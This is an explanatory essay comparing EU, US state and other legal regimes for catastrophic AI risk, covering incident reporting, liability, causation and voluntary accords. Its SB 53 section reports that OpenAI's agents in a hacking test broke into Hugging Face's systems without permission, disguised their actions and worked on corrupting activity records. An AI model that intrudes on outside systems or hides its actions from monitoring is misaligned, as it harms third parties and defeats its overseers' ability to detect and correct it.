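As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under its systemic-risk rules if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as its autonomy and number of business users. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

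The company must test the model, including by trying to attack it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power matters more than any fine for preventing extinction, because the Commission can use it before the harm occurs.

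The Act is binding, but the Code of Practice that details these duties is voluntary. A company that signs the Code can use it as evidence of compliance with the Act, while one that doesn't must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign, but both have the same legal duties as the others. Signing mainly makes those duties more specific. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whereas the Code gives signatories two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death. Signatories still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

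The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. This gap is important because most of the damage at Hugging Face came from such a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers internal use as well. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

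- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to match California's definition, through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the same definition in the version the state senate passed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the amended text sets it at 50, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York and California now share a definition.

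| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Harm that counts | Serious harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, at scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | As in California | As in California |
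| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement to the state | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
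| Start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states treat extinction no differently from a disaster that kills 51 people, since both exceed the threshold of 50. The words "single incident" also exclude a gradual loss of control in which no one event does enough damage. A developer need not count the risk from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It therefore cannot exclude a risk merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

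### How much the state laws change

SB 53 makes a large developer legally responsible for following its own safety framework, which was previously a voluntary promise, and lets California penalise it for failing to do so. If OpenAI broke its rule about halting development of a model it rates Critical, the state's attorney general could take it to court. But the developer still writes the framework. It must describe its capability thresholds, but nobody has to approve them. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since a company can be penalised for breaking its commitments, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible and to word its promises vaguely.

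The penalties are small. The maximum fine is $1 million, which a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about every 26 minutes. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while debating the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53's incident rules might not have covered the worst incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the break-in. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage appears to have been far below the $1 billion threshold. The break-in could still count if a model deceived OpenAI to get around controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially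 higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to elicit deception. The agents were in a hacking test, some of them disguised their actions, and they were working on ways to corrupt activity records, so there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the break-in. The rule needs rewriting to remove this doubt. States could require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not it hurts anyone.

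California's SB 53 gives employees strong but narrow protection. If staff responsible for managing these risks show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But lawmakers took contractors out of the bill, and the law lists only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to outside evaluators. It may therefore be of little help to the two former OpenAI employees who believe the company dismissed them over their contact with evaluators.

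Illinois goes furthest on independent checks. The senate's version bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass with a dangerous model.

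California's lawmakers chose this light approach deliberately. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a May 2025 background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, described the risks from frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly existential. In its analysis of SB 53, the committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

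By September 2026, the main sponsors of all three state laws were asking developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They did not see this as a replacement for legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. A developer can hardly claim to have done enough by complying with these laws if the people who wrote them do not think them sufficient.

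### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, based largely on the UN Guiding Principles, requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment, prevent or end it, and help to remedy harm they have caused. The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and narrowed it in early 2026. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. They must comply from July 2029. The amendments limited fines to 3% of worldwide turnover and removed a common European rule on civil liability, so whether victims can sue depends on national law.

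Google and Microsoft sell enough in Europe for the directive to apply to them. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered only if their European sales stay above the threshold. The French developer Mistral has too few employees to be covered. A company's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are.

The directive protects the right to life and sets no upper limit on the harm it covers, so it would apply to a loss of control during a company's own tests. It is less clear that the directive covers misuse, because once a product leaves the company, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store the product for the company, not what buyers do with it. A criminal who used a chatbot to make a virus would be outside its scope. The victims could argue that releasing the model without safeguards was the developer's own act, but no court has decided this. Under the Guiding Principles,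 that argument would be unnecessary, because they also cover harm linked to a developer's products through a customer.

### Milieudefensie v Shell

Judges can also apply human rights standards to companies through general law. In 2019, Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth) and several other organisations sued Shell to make it cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The target included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel.

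No Dutch statute required such a cut. The claimants relied instead on the unwritten standard of care in Dutch tort law, which requires people and companies to take reasonable care towards others. *Retos de la transición energética*, a Spanish journal issue on human rights and the energy transition, explains that the district court interpreted this standard in light of the right to life, the right to private and family life, climate science and non-binding standards for companies, including the UN Guiding Principles. In May 2021 the court ordered the full 45% cut.

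The Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the order on 12 November 2024. But according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, it agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions because of climate-related human rights obligations. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) describes the outcome as a duty to reduce emissions without a specific percentage.

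Shell already had plans to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys, so the court saw no imminent breach there. For customers' emissions, the judges found no scientific agreement on the percentage cut that a particular company should achieve, and they could not derive one for Shell's mix of oil and gas from global or industry averages. They also doubted that an order would work, because other companies could sell any fuel that Shell stopped reselling.

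Milieudefensie objects that a duty with no target is too open-ended, which is hard to deny. Shell considers the appeal ruling correct. It argued before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026 that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast an opinion from the court's independent adviser, the Advocate General, in late 2026 or early 2027, and a judgment by the third quarter of 2027. The Supreme Court could still change both the appeal court's reasoning about the duty and its refusal to set a numerical target.

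Other courts have moved in a similar direction. A Paris court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers' use of its oil and gas, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2025 that due diligence duties extend to companies, according to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *From Aspiration To Exposure* (2026). All these rulings are about the climate, and none mentions AI.

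### From emissions to AI

The first half of the Dutch reasoning applies quite well to AI. If the right to life helps determine how careful an oil company must be, it should do the same for a company whose product might kill people. The Paris ruling adds some support for counting harm that occurs when customers use the product.

The evidence that AI could cause human extinction is much weaker than the evidence for climate change. Shell and Milieudefensie agreed on the basic climate science, and the appeal court did not let a group that disputes it join the case. A court hearing a claim about extinction would have to choose between experts who disagree about whether the danger exists. Even with decades of measurements, judges could not determine the percentage by which Shell must cut its emissions, so they are very unlikely to set a maximum probability of extinction for OpenAI.

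But they might not need one. A claimant could ask for a particular precaution, such as testing a model's containment before training continues, and the court could compare the developer's conduct with what other developers do. Milieudefensie has turned to more specific decisions in its second case against Shell, which is about investment in new oil and gas. Shell has "decisive control" over that investment (Loyens & Loeff, *Background of the Shell litigation*). A developer has at least as much control over whether to start a training run.

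The argument that others would supply the same product is also weaker for AI than for petrol. A motorist can buy the same petrol from another company, but when a developer prevents its own model from escaping, no rival automatically recreates that danger. The argument is stronger for misuse, because a criminal who cannot use one chatbot may find another.

A developer with a good safety framework could still defend itself as Shell did, by showing that it already plans to do what the claimant wants. It could also argue that courts cannot impose duties beyond those in the EU AI Act. The appeal court rejected a similar argument from Shell, holding that Shell's duty of care could go beyond existing climate rules. A more basic problem is that the leading developers are American, so a Dutch court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction. American courts would not be bound by its interpretation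 of human rights.

### Negligence and the problem of causation

In the United States, claimants would more likely rely on negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury.

Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radio receivers. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owners at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that went down. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution and

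cost of the precaution < reduction in probability × size of the loss

Suppose delaying a model for three weeks to repair its containment would cost a developer $300 million and halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The repair would prevent $500 million of expected damage, so under the formula, skipping it would be careless. If the original chance were 1 in 10,000, the repair would prevent only $50 million of expected damage, and skipping it would not be careless. A court applying the formula therefore needs the same uncertain probabilities as the company.

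Voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, as Kierans and colleagues conclude, because courts judge companies by reasonable practice, though that force is limited. A court can treat a published standard, or a company's own framework, as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. But nobody can win a negligence case merely by showing that a company ignored a standard, and an American judge would probably give a technical standard more weight than the UN Guiding Principles.

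Causation is harder to prove than carelessness. Consider again the criminals who make a virus with a chatbot's help. The victims generally have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Suppose the group had a 20% chance of success without the chatbot and 50% with it. Given that the attack succeeded, the probability that the chatbot made the difference is

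(50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60%

which is just enough. If the group already had a 30% chance, the result is 40%, and the victims lose, although the chatbot made success much more likely. In practice nobody would know either percentage. The developer holds the records of the conversations, and if the criminals ran an open model on their own computers there may be no records at all.

The developer could also argue that the criminals' deliberate act was the real cause. That defence is weaker when the missing precaution should have prevented just such a crime. If the group used four companies' models, the victims might not be able to prove whose advice mattered. In 1980 California's highest court solved a similar problem for a harmful drug by making manufacturers pay according to their market share. But the manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards,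 so a careful developer with many customers could have to pay most of the damages.

European victims will find it somewhat easier to claim compensation. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its new product liability rules treat software as a product and do not require victims to prove carelessness. The rules apply to products sold from December 2026. A court may presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely.

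A loss of control raises fewer problems of causation, because no criminal's act comes between the model and the damage. But courts normally award damages only after somebody has suffered harm, which is too late for an extinction-level risk. The only kind of judgment that could help is a court order to stop the conduct beforehand. California's suit against OpenAI partly takes this route, by treating the company's conduct as a public nuisance, a wrong that a public authority can ask a court to stop on behalf of the community.

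### Voluntary undertakings

Governments and companies have also agreed on several texts that nobody can enforce directly. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 points include testing systems throughout their life, reporting their limitations, securing them, and sharing information about incidents. The code covers weapons and models that copy themselves, and refers companies to the UN Guiding Principles. Under the code, developers should not build systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights", but the G7 did not define "substantial" or attach a penalty, which weakens the rule. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' reports on how they apply the code, but submitting one is voluntary.

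On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Donald Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Illinois has a similar rule on auditors, but it can fine a company that does not hire one.

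French President Emmanuel Macron said in a message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that the Paris Call for AI Security had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by November 2026. He argued, dpa-AFX reported, that companies should have to agree to its principles before selling in a market. If governments required this, signing would no longer be voluntary for companies that wanted to sell in those markets.

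At the close of the Bridgetown summit, hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The proposed framework is further from binding law than the other texts because it contains nothing yet for companies to follow. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start the talks.

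A company can face legal consequences for what it says about a voluntary promise. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer that publicly claimed to follow the White House accord, but had never appointed the auditor, could face a penalty for that claim even though nobody could sue it for breaking the accord.
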